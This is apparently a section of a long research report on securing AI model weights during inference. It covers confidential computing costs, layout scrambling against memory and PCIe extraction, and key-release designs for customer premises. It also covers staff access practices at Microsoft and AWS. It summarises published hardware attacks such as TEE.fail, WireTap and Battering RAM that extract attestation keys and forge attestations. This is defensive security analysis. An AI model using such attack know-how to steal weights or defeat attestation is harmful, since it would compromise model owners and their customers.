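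A fleet of 2,000 replicas would need about 62 more to serve the same demand with a 3% loss, and about 353 more with a 15% loss. The larger increase would matter to owners who can't get enough chips, so it makes sense for them to adapt the serving software before deciding that confidential computing is too expensive.

All of these tests ran within a single machine. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data must pass through both hosts' processors. That would slow some of the fast methods for copying weights between neighbouring machines. It would also complicate services that process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. Asad and Grunseid did not measure either effect. Engineers also lose some debugging tools, because detailed timing data from the chip could leak secrets.

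### Who runs it

Several companies run inference in TEEs, mainly to protect users' data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs models in confidential virtual machines checked by Intel's attestation service. Cohere's *Security Model* says the aim is to hide customers' prompts and answers from everyone else involved, including Cohere. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says Apple, Google and Meta run comparable systems. *OpenPcc* says outsiders can hardly verify Google's system, because Google publishes neither the source code nor a compiled program to inspect.

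Such a system could use the same machinery to protect weights, but a promise about prompts does not show that it does. The LessWrong post gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private clouds of this kind by mid-2027, which suggests that neither had done so when it was written.

Anthropic has not announced that it uses the white paper's design. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety roadmap, shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. In April it chose two other projects instead. The proposed study suggests that Anthropic had not adopted confidential computing everywhere, but some of its serving machines may already use it.

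In October, Anthropic (2026) announced plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for data-centre and platform security because it is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines. Its public roadmap does not mention TEEs or encrypted weights, but Anthropic removes details that might help attackers, so the omission is only weak evidence that it does not use either.

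## What the owner of the hardware can still read: experiments on memory and data links

If a model's owner releases encrypted weights only to verified machines, the weights' security depends on those machines keeping out the people who own and service them. Researchers have tested these protections by tapping data links and copying memory, on ordinary servers and on servers with trusted execution environments (TEEs).

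### Rebuilding a model from raw bytes

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to resist two attacks on ordinary servers, Hermes and TunnelS. In Hermes, the attacker attaches a recording device to the PCIe link between the host and the accelerator. The recordings alone were enough to rebuild a neural network exactly. TunnelS copies the accelerator's memory, using spare capacity on the same link while the model keeps answering requests. It is unclear how much access TunnelS needs, because Jain and colleagues describe it in one place as the work of a neighbouring host with a modified driver and in another as an attack by someone with physical access to the accelerator.

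They consider attackers in three positions:

- someone who controls another machine in the data centre and can reach the server over a shared management network or through altered drivers
- someone who controls an accelerator on the same high-speed fabric as the victim's
- someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it

All of these attackers get raw bytes without the serving software's record of which bytes belong to which part of the model. They can usually manage without it because the software arranges weights in a regular pattern. To run fast, it puts each layer in one unbroken stretch of accelerator memory and places the layers in order. In one example from the paper, the first five layers are spaced at exactly equal intervals. An attacker who notices the spacing can work out where each layer starts and how big it is.

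### Scrambling the layout

CloakLM disrupts this pattern in three ways. It fills the idle PCIe link with harmless traffic, which obscures the real transfers and slows anyone copying memory through the link. It loads the layers in random order. It also scatters the two-megabyte memory pages that hold the weights, and can scatter them again while the model runs. The serving software keeps a map of where everything went, so the model's answers do not change.

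Jain and colleagues ran CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S chips with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (14 and 30 billion). They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check guesses against.

| Test | Ordinary layout | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama 3.1's address ranges held in unbroken memory | 91% | 2% |
| Rebuilding a model from copied memory in about eight hours | Worked up to 11 gigabytes | Failed even at 64 megabytes |
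| Copying 48 gigabytes over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The classifier chose between two answers, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay in generating text once the model was running. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per chip, and repeating it every 1,500 steps left overall performance stable. That averages about a millisecond per step, which could matter more on a newer chip that completes each step in only a few milliseconds.

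The extra PCIe traffic slowed loading more, adding 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one, or a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes longer to load, which would cancel out the gains from fast loading software. An owner could turn off the extra traffic and still use the other two layers of defence.

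The extra traffic alone also delays an attacker only briefly. If a replica of the two-terabyte model has 250 gigabytes on each of eight chips, an attacker copying all eight at once at the measured speeds would need about four minutes without the extra traffic and 42 minutes with it. The weights stay in place for days, so the attacker can easily wait, and most of the protection has to come from the scrambling.

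Jain and colleagues logged transfers in software and simulated the traffic rather than building the recording device that Hermes needs. They tried to rebuild a small classifier, not a language model, and did not test an attack from a neighbouring accelerator. Even without CloakLM, the largest model they rebuilt was 11 gigabytes, less than a hundredth the size of the two-terabyte example. Their stated goal is to make rebuilding a model cost more than training one, but they showed only that one search method did not succeed within eight hours. An attacker who knows about the scrambling might find a better method.

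The CloakLM paper acknowledges that the method makes theft harder but does not make the weights secret. It fails against anyone who has taken over the host's operating system or the layer beneath it, because that person can read the map. In a rented data centre, the cloud company often controls that lower layer, so CloakLM does little against the operator's own administrators. It is most useful against other tenants and against technicians who can attach a probe but cannot log in.

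### Access control in accelerator memory

TEEs are meant to keep those administrators out. NVIDIA's confidential mode should stop TunnelS, because the chip refuses outside requests to read its protected memory, and Hermes, because PCIe traffic is encrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that links between chips are encrypted on Blackwell but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to Jain and colleagues, this protection does not cover networks between racks, and one machine without confidential computing can leave a gap in it.

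Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt the weights in accelerator memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Blackwell's B100 does and the older H100 does not, but they could not test a B100 because no cloud company then offered one in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that both generations control access to this memory without encrypting it.

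NVIDIA's documents are not conclusive but fit the second account somewhat better. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, but that remark covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and both papers say Hopper's memory is unencrypted. The encryption they describe as new in Blackwell is on data links. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) state that one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 server edition, encrypts traffic to its external memory, but do not say this about the B200, the larger chip used for frontier models. A likely reason is that the RTX card's memory sits in separate chips on the circuit board, where a probe could reach the wires, while the B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor.

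It is unclear whether NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, changes this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that a Vera Rubin rack will protect execution and memory across 72 GPUs, but "protect" could mean access control rather than encryption. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Vera Rubin encrypts data travelling between processors, but does not mention data stored in GPU memory.

Unencrypted accelerator memory is probably harder to exploit than it sounds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe dense layers of connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Gu and colleagues also found that NVIDIA leaves much of the system undocumented and closed, so outsiders have to take much of its protection on trust.

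### Attacking the processor beside the accelerator

An attacker can more cheaply target the TEE on the host's main processor, which handles the weights first and configures the accelerator. Gu and colleagues note that breaking this TEE also undermines the GPU's protection.

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three physical attacks on these processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and the server. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

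| Attack | Memory type | Cost of interposer | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation signing key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines, signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

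According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses so that the attacker can corrupt data or replay old contents. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, reports that it gets past the fixes Intel and AMD released after an earlier attack, BadRAM.

In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker only observes encrypted data moving to and from memory. Both attacks work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always looks the same. An attacker who observes enough encrypted data can match its patterns to known values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel moved to this weaker encryption when it raised the amount of memory a TEE could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Operators serving large models need the extra memory, so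 they can't go back to the old design.

This method is poorly suited to reading terabytes of weights, which contain few repeated patterns, but a thief needs only a short key. On a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign attestations for software running outside any TEE. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for WireTap. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues took an application's private key straight from protected memory, so securing the attestation keys alone would not be enough.

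The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running an unprotected workload, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They did not need to compromise the GPU or own one running in confidential mode.

TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A burglar would probably have only physical access and a remote hacker only control of the operating system, but a cloud company's staff could together have both. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, although such a setup had previously been estimated to cost around $170,000. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so an unexplained shutdown is a warning sign, but it would not reveal an interposer fitted before delivery.

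### What the chip makers exclude

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attack does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fixes for the same reason. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not fix the encryption on existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

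NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Its white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and specifies that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data or code. But it relies on Intel and AMD to protect data in host memory, and their protections exclude interposer attacks. NVIDIA updated the white paper two months before TEE.fail appeared.

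The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company and wants protection from other tenants or a hacked administrator account, but much less so for a weight owner who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. The affected processors also do not meet RAND's SL4 requirement for physical resistance.

Vendors sometimes fix problems they exclude from their threat models. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released updates in December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access, though it still considered the attack outside its threat model. The flaw was in firmware, which AMD could update.

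A 2026 attack called Fabricked needs no physical access, so locks and cameras are not enough to protect an owner from it. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host can use flaws in how AMD's processors route memory during startup to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and to forge its attestation. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. Confidential computing is mainly supposed to stop malicious hosts, so AMD cannot dismiss this attack as out of scope in the same way.

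The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory without relying on the host processor, and for tamper protection around memory that holds unencrypted weights. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the host processor from the trusted hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so laboratories have to press chip makers for them early.

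### Tying keys to sites

A forged attestation is especially dangerous in a fleet because a KMS may accept it far from the server whose attestation key was stolen. The forgery can contain an approved measurement and the thief's own public key, so in the key-release exchange described earlier, the KMS would send the data key to the thief. If every region's KMS accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, a thief who extracts the attestation key from one server at the worst-guarded site can request data keys in all ten regions.

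That thief may not need one of the fleet's servers. If the KMS does not check which processor an attestation comes from, a thief could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign an attestation for the KMS. The thief would still need access to the KMS and a copy of the encrypted weights, but the design treats those files as safe to keep in ordinary storage.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the KMS either require evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility or accept only individual processors known to be in one. For a fleet, the second approach would mean a separate list of accepted processors for each site. The KMS in Frankfurt would then reject a processor registered in Virginia, as well as one bought second-hand. The list should also record which accelerators belong with which host, because TEE.fail used a GPU attestation from another computer.

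This would be manageable for the imaginary fleet of 2,000 hosts. With two processors in each host, the lists would hold 4,000 processors. If the operators replaced 5% of the hosts each year, the owner would change about four entries a week. Removing a server's entries when it leaves the building matters as much as adding them, because a discarded processor can still sign attestations.

The lists work only if each region also has its own encryption key, as described earlier. If sites shared a key, a thief who got it through the weakest site could open any site's files. In the earlier probability model, tying both keys and approvals to individual sites moves this attack from the shared risk q to one site's risk p. It also lets the owner cut off a compromised site without disturbing the rest.

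Someone who breaks a listed processor at one site can still obtain that site's key, and with it the whole model if the site serves all of it. The model's owner can limit that loss by sending the newest model only to sites with good physical security, such as the hardened buildings that some proposals call for.

The model owner also has to trust whoever supplies the lists. An owner who rents from a cloud company may never see the servers, and would have to rely on that company to say which processor is in which building. That is good enough against a thief outside the company or a dishonest technician who cannot edit the inventory, but not against the company itself, which could register a processor it has already compromised.

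## Running a closed model on a customer's own hardware: NVIDIA's design and the Weight Custody Manifest

When a bank or ministry runs a closed model in its own building, the customer is also the operator. It has a motive to steal the weights, since with a copy it could stop paying for the model, and it can work on the machines in private for months. An egress limit doesn't help, because the stolen weights never have to leave the building.

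### Who offers this now

Google appears to have gone furthest. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software in customers' own data centres, offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. Early users included Singapore's GovTech agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, so customers may not be getting Google's largest model.

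SpaceXAI promised in May to bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, and NVIDIA now lists the partnership among its customer stories. Dell also lists Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, among the products it offers, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's weights are on customers' premises, because an agent can run on a customer's machine and call a model elsewhere. Claude runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's infrastructure in all of the sales routes described earlier.

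### NVIDIA's division of labour

In June 2026, NVIDIA updated a reference architecture, a general design for others to follow, for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and a confidential virtual machine in the customer's building decrypts it after passing attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control as follows:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
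|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the virtual machine's contents, the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Who may send requests, where answers go, what the system logs | Readable weights or keys |
| Whoever runs the machines | Hardware, host software, network, the power switch | Readable weights, keys or the running model's memory |
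| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the KMS | Administrator rights on the machines |

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the developer put the keys and the release conditions in a KMS on the customer's premises. The example implementation uses products from the security company Fortanix, which can run in the customer's building or as a hosted service, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. In either case the developer is supposed to control the conditions, but NVIDIA leaves it to each deployment to name the service's owner. The design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so if the customer's staff administer the KMS, the developer is relying on the people it wanted to keep out.

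The customer has to run a virtual machine that it did not build and cannot log in to. It can check the developer's signature on the software and compare the software's measurement with the agreed one, but neither check shows what the software does. For more assurance, NVIDIA suggests source-code reviews, outside audits or reproducible builds. The customer also controls the network. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the virtual machine can reach only the key service and a few other approved addresses, which leaves a dishonest developer few ways to send data out.

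The developer sees no prompts, answers or usage data unless the customer allows it. It therefore can't look for misuse in the usual way or notice that a customer is collecting answers to train a rival model. NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes safety filters, training, fine-tuning and managing a fleet of these virtual machines. A developer could build filters into the software it supplies, but would not learn what they blocked.

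NVIDIA's *Introduction* says the design protects both the developer's weights and the customer's data. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use). TEE.fail, the memory attack described earlier, requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A customer who owns the building and runs the host has both. Against such a customer, the design mostly protects the weights from ordinary administrators and casual copying, and a determined thief who can tamper with the hardware might still get them. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's GPU protection a major step forward, but found that it does not always protect the information surrounding the encrypted data.

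The example NVIDIA validated is also small for a frontier model. Each confidential virtual machine has one RTX PRO 6000 GPU with about 96 gigabytes of memory, less than a twentieth of what the two-terabyte model needs. NVIDIA does list larger chips, including the B200, as supported.

NVIDIA now describes an alternative in which the AI laboratory operates dedicated machines itself, even if someone else owns them. The customer can still open the server but no longer controls the operating system, and TEE.fail requires both. The customer must, however, trust the laboratory's administrators with its data.

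### A driver update that stops the service

Suppose a hospital runs a closed model on eight machines under NVIDIA's design. The GPU driver is inside the virtual machine, so the hospital cannot update it on the host. The software supplier sends a new version of the virtual machine with a newer driver. The hospital's staff install it on all eight machines at 9 p.m. on Friday, before the developer has approved it.

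1. Restarting clears the weights from memory, so each machine has to request the key again.
2. The key service sends a fresh challenge, and the machine returns signed evidence that includes the new measurement.
3. The new measurement is not on the approved list, so the service refuses the key and logs the reason. The machine has only the encrypted model and cannot serve it.
4. The developer reviews the new version on Monday, adds its measurement to the list at 9 a.m., and the machines can get the key.

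The hospital has been without the model for 60 hours. If its staff had updated one machine first, they would have lost only an eighth of their capacity. They can go back to the old driver if the developer still approves it. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for approving new measurements before an update and keeping the old ones so that customers can roll back. But if the new driver fixes a serious flaw, the developer may already have removed the old version from the approved list.

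Emergency access doesn't override the refusal. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, staff may restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but they still can't get the keys or see inside it. A hospital that depends on the model therefore needs the developer to have someone available to approve changes at weekends.

A measurement can also change without an update. According to NVIDIA, some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This changes the chip's measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 don't recognise the repair as legitimate, so attestation fails. Under this design, the customer would need the developer to approve a virtual machine with a newer driver before the repaired chip could serve the model again.

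### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for writing down the conditions under which a machine may decrypt a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The standard could give developers a common format for agreements they would otherwise have to build into each key service separately.

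The manifest is a file that accompanies the model. It identifies the exact weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software and specifies what hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The key-release service must be configured in advance to accept only a specific manifest. Otherwise a customer could write a more permissive one, sign it with their own keys and present it as genuine.

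In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a public demonstration program that creates and signs a manifest, then requests the key twice. The service releases the key when the request contains the approved measurement. It refuses the other request, whose measurement represents altered software, because that measurement is not on the approved list.

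The demonstration runs as ordinary software, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder for the real key. It loads no weights and doesn't test whether a chip can keep them secret. Its accompanying test suite passed all 91 checks, but it also uses invented processor certificates and skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. These tests show that the rules work as written when the evidence can be trusted, which is useful for anyone writing compatible software.

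OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the system works on real hardware, but a cloud customer does not control the building that houses the servers. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and a customer with unsupervised physical access to the hardware is well placed to try. Siddique warns that an approved program could still contain a function that exports the weights.

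### When permission expires

NVIDIA's design checks a machine when it requests the key. The Weight Custody Manifest also requires machines to renew their permission at set intervals. A machine that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and erase its key.

Expiry is especially useful when the KMS is in the customer's building. If the developer can revoke access only by sending that KMS an instruction, the customer could disconnect it and keep running the model under the old rules. Expiry prevents this if permission has to be renewed by a service outside the customer's control, because a disconnected model stops when its permission runs out.

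The renewal interval is a trade-off between quick revocation and reliability. With daily renewal, a customer whose contract has ended could use the model for up to another day. Hourly renewal would cut that to an hour, but a short network failure could stop a paying customer's service.

The serving software has to enforce the deadline, which is harder than writing it into a file and requires a clock that the customer can't slow down. Siddique also notes that marking a key as erased in a program's records does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The machine has to clear the weights from accelerator memory too.

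Suppose the hospital's contract ends and the developer disables its key. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a machine that starts up afterwards should fail to decrypt the model. If daily renewal is also required, machines already running should stop within a day. The encrypted files left on the hospital's disks are then useless unless someone has kept a copy of the key.

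Revocation does not affect a copy of the weights that someone at the hospital extracted a month earlier. That copy is an ordinary file that will run on any suitable machine without authorization. A stolen data key is nearly as bad, because it can still decrypt the old files after the developer changes the key for future deliveries. The developer can withhold later models and take the hospital to court, and a watermark unique to each customer could help show where a leaked copy came from. If each customer also had a separate key, one stolen from the hospital would not open another customer's files.

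### Keeping an essential part elsewhere

Another approach is to give the customer an incomplete model. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a small but important part of the weights on a machine the developer trusts, while the customer's machine does most of the calculation with the rest. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, assume that an attacker fully controls the customer's machine.

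A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, or matrix, W. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into a sum of simpler pieces, ranked by size. SLIP keeps the largest few as a secret part S and gives the customer the exposed remainder E, so that

W = S + E

To process an input x, the layer has to calculate Wx. If the customer's machine could see a layer's inputs and outputs for enough requests, its owner could work out S by solving equations. SLIP therefore hides them with random noise:

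1. The trusted machine picks random numbers r in advance and calculates Er.
2. When a request arrives, it sends x + r to the customer's machine and calculates Sx itself.
3. The customer's machine returns E(x + r).
4. The trusted machine subtracts Er to get Ex, then adds Sx to get the correct Wx.

The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so the masked input looks completely random to the customer. The noise cancels out exactly, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

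The main drawback is the delay from communication between the two machines. Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified version of Llama 2 with a third of its layers split. The customer's machine took about 150 milliseconds, data transfer 71 and the trusted machine less than one. A larger model over a longer distance could be much slower. If a model splits 33 layers and each needs one 20-millisecond exchange, communication adds 660 milliseconds per token, or five and a half minutes for a 500-token answer. Attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, need two exchanges each.

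Refael and colleagues report that the trusted machine does only 1.5% of the operations, but this figure seems to leave out the preparation. Calculating Er for a layer takes as much arithmetic as the customer's machine does for that layer, and secure masking needs new random numbers every time. The developer can do this work when demand is low, but still has to pay for it.

The trusted machine also receives the customer's input, so this design does not work for a customer who wants to keep its data in the building. Putting the trusted part in a TEE at the customer's site would solve this and remove most of the delay, but it would also put the secret part back inside hardware that the customer can open.

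The experiments suggest that a model can depend heavily on a small secret part. In some layers of GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, removing fewer than ten pieces from a single block (a group of layers) raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 to thousands. Fine-tuning the exposed part of Phi-2 on a public dataset failed to repair the model when the customer's machine did 92–97.5% of the calculation, but recovery became easier when it did more. The experiments used small models and a modest attack, and a thief trying to avoid the cost of training a frontier model could afford far more retraining.

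The proof also assumes that the secret part is large enough to prevent such a recovery, and that the customer's machine follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. A hostile customer could instead return deliberately wrong results and study how the answers change, so the proof does not cover everything the attacker described in the paper could do.

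## Round-the-clock staff access to production machines: Microsoft's escorts and Amazon's no-access design

A company that serves its model from its own or rented machines can keep customers away from the hardware but still needs people to repair it. A global service is in use at all hours, because night in Virginia is daytime in Tokyo. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter from a handbook on running large services, explains that on-call engineers diagnose a fault, limit its effects, then fix it or pass it on. Most of Google's teams needed people for this because they had not fully automated their operational work.

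### Repairs that expose the weights

If a serving machine starts returning garbled answers at 3 a.m., the engineer on call would normally stop sending it requests, read its logs and restart the serving program, then replace the machine if that fails. None of these steps requires reading the weights. But if the replacement develops the same fault, the engineer may need to look inside the running program.

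Laboratories do not publish their repair procedures, so the tasks below come from ordinary cloud practice.

| Task | Why an engineer might need it | How it exposes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory dump | The serving program crashes or hangs | It copies host memory, perhaps including weights, into a file |
| Debugger | Answers are wrong or slow | It can read whatever the program can, including the decryption key |
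| Disk snapshot | A disk reports errors or the machine won't start | It copies cached weight files, which matters if they are unencrypted or the thief can get the key |
| Change to key policy | New machines cannot load the model | It can give another account permission to decrypt |

Confidential computing should make the first two useless to the host's administrator. It does not restrict an engineer who can log in to the protected virtual machine, so the owner has to leave the debugging tools out of that machine too.

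Serving machines are easier to manage this way than a bank's database server. They are interchangeable and hold nothing unique, so staff can wipe a faulty one instead of repairing it. Staff can also try to reproduce the fault on a test machine loaded with random numbers in place of the weights. The chip does much the same arithmetic, so this works for many crashes and slowdowns, but not for faults that show up only in the content of the answers.

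### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each is away for eight weeks a year on holiday, sick leave or training, the number rises to about five. A two-person rule doubles it to about ten.

If every site has its own staff, the total grows with the number of sites. The alternative is to have three hubs, eight time zones apart, each looking after the whole fleet during its own working day. Each hub covers 56 hours a week, which takes 1.65 people per seat after leave, or 3.3 for a pair. Rounding up to whole people gives these totals:

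| Arrangement | One person on duty | Two on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sites, each with its own staff | 50 | 100 |
| Forty sites, each with its own staff | 200 | 400 |
| Three hubs for the whole fleet | 6 | 12 |

One pair might not keep up with a large fleet. But even with five pairs on duty at once, the hubs would need 51 people, about half as many as ten separately staffed sites.

Google calculates staffing differently because its on-call engineers have other work and respond when an alarm goes off. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, a single-site team needs at least eight engineers to provide a primary and a secondary if each person is on call one week a month. A team split between two sites needs about six at each. Google prefers to split teams where there is enough work, partly because night shifts harm health.

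Hubs also reduce the number of people a thief could target. At the earlier example's yearly risk of 0.1% per person, the chance of losing the weights through one of them would be 9.5% with a hundred people and 1.2% with twelve. A hub engineer's login may work in every region, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so for theft, the number of people usually matters more than how many regions each login reaches. Reach matters more for sabotage, because someone who steals a hub login could damage the whole fleet, while a site technician's login would reach only one site. The owner can limit this risk by making each hub's logins work only during its shift, with an exception for emergencies.

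Every site still needs technicians to replace failed drives and cables. They need physical access but no login, and the hub engineers need only a login. Keeping the two groups separate makes an attack like TEE.fail harder, because the attack requires both kinds of access.

Handing work over by time zone also puts engineers in several countries, under several governments. Some customers forbid that.

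### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. In July 2025, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China, India and Europe to work on the department's cloud systems. The engineers were not allowed to access the systems themselves, so cleared workers in the United States, called digital escorts, entered commands for them. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The arrangement did not involve model weights, but a laboratory that relies on distant specialists could easily end up with a similar one.

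A repair went roughly like this:

1. An engineer in China filed a ticket for a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a Microsoft Teams call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted them into the federal cloud, usually with little inspection.

One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges with China-based staff each month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour, required a Secret-level clearance, and listed specific technical skills as desirable but not required. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought such a script could do only limited damage,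 and said the escort provided "a recording and a witness".

An escort can stop an engineer who openly asks to see a password file. A script is much harder to judge, because the escort has to understand the system it will run on. On a serving machine, a script that collects error logs could also save a memory dump to storage the engineer can read. An escort who had never worked on the serving software would probably paste the script in.

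Microsoft told ProPublica that, in addition to escorts, it used automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews requests. Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works, so outsiders cannot tell how much it made up for the escorts' lack of expertise. A current escort expected malicious changes to be found eventually, but did not know whether they would be found before they did damage. ProPublica found no evidence that any engineer had used the arrangement to attack the government.

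Microsoft could have hired Americans to do the work directly, as Defense Department officials suggested at the time. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with them for Microsoft, said the labour costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based teams to support Defense Department clouds, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern in August, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation. Microsoft had repeatedly said that it told the government about the escorts, but a security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers. The company also confirmed using a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other parts of the government.

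The Pentagon issued new rules in September. ProPublica reported that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems, and that escorts must be technically qualified in what they supervise. Cloud companies must also log who escorted whom, each foreign worker's country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes a law from that December that bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud.

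The ban on certain countries is easier to enforce than the rule about skill. The escort who spoke to ProPublica said the work was too varied for anyone to learn enough about all of it. Someone who could reliably judge a specialist's commands could often do the repair alone, so hiring such people would remove much of the saving that made escorts attractive. Any two-person rule for model weights has the same problem. If the second person approves whatever a more expert colleague proposes, the rule still prevents a thief with only one stolen login from acting unseen, but it does little to stop a dishonest expert.

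### Amazon's servers without a login

Amazon has tried to design its servers so that maintenance staff don't need a supervisor. AWS states that nobody can log in to the host servers in its Nitro System or read the memory of customers' virtual machines on them. Almost all the virtual machines that Amazon now rents out run on Nitro. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of administrative commands, which require authentication, are logged and cannot return customer data. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* explains that Nitro has no equivalent of the "root" user, the administrator with full control of an ordinary server.

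The hardware supports this restriction. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes separate cards in each server that handle networking, storage and management. One of them, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and Amazon's control plane. AWS's *Passive communications design* says the controller waits for authorized commands and never opens a connection on the control plane network. The hypervisor, the layer that divides the server among customers, has no network software and no interactive mode.

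Because of the no-access design, Amazon's engineers cannot debug some rare faults on the machine where they occur. They have to reproduce these faults with the customer's help on separate test hardware, which AWS concedes is less convenient.

#### Who checked it

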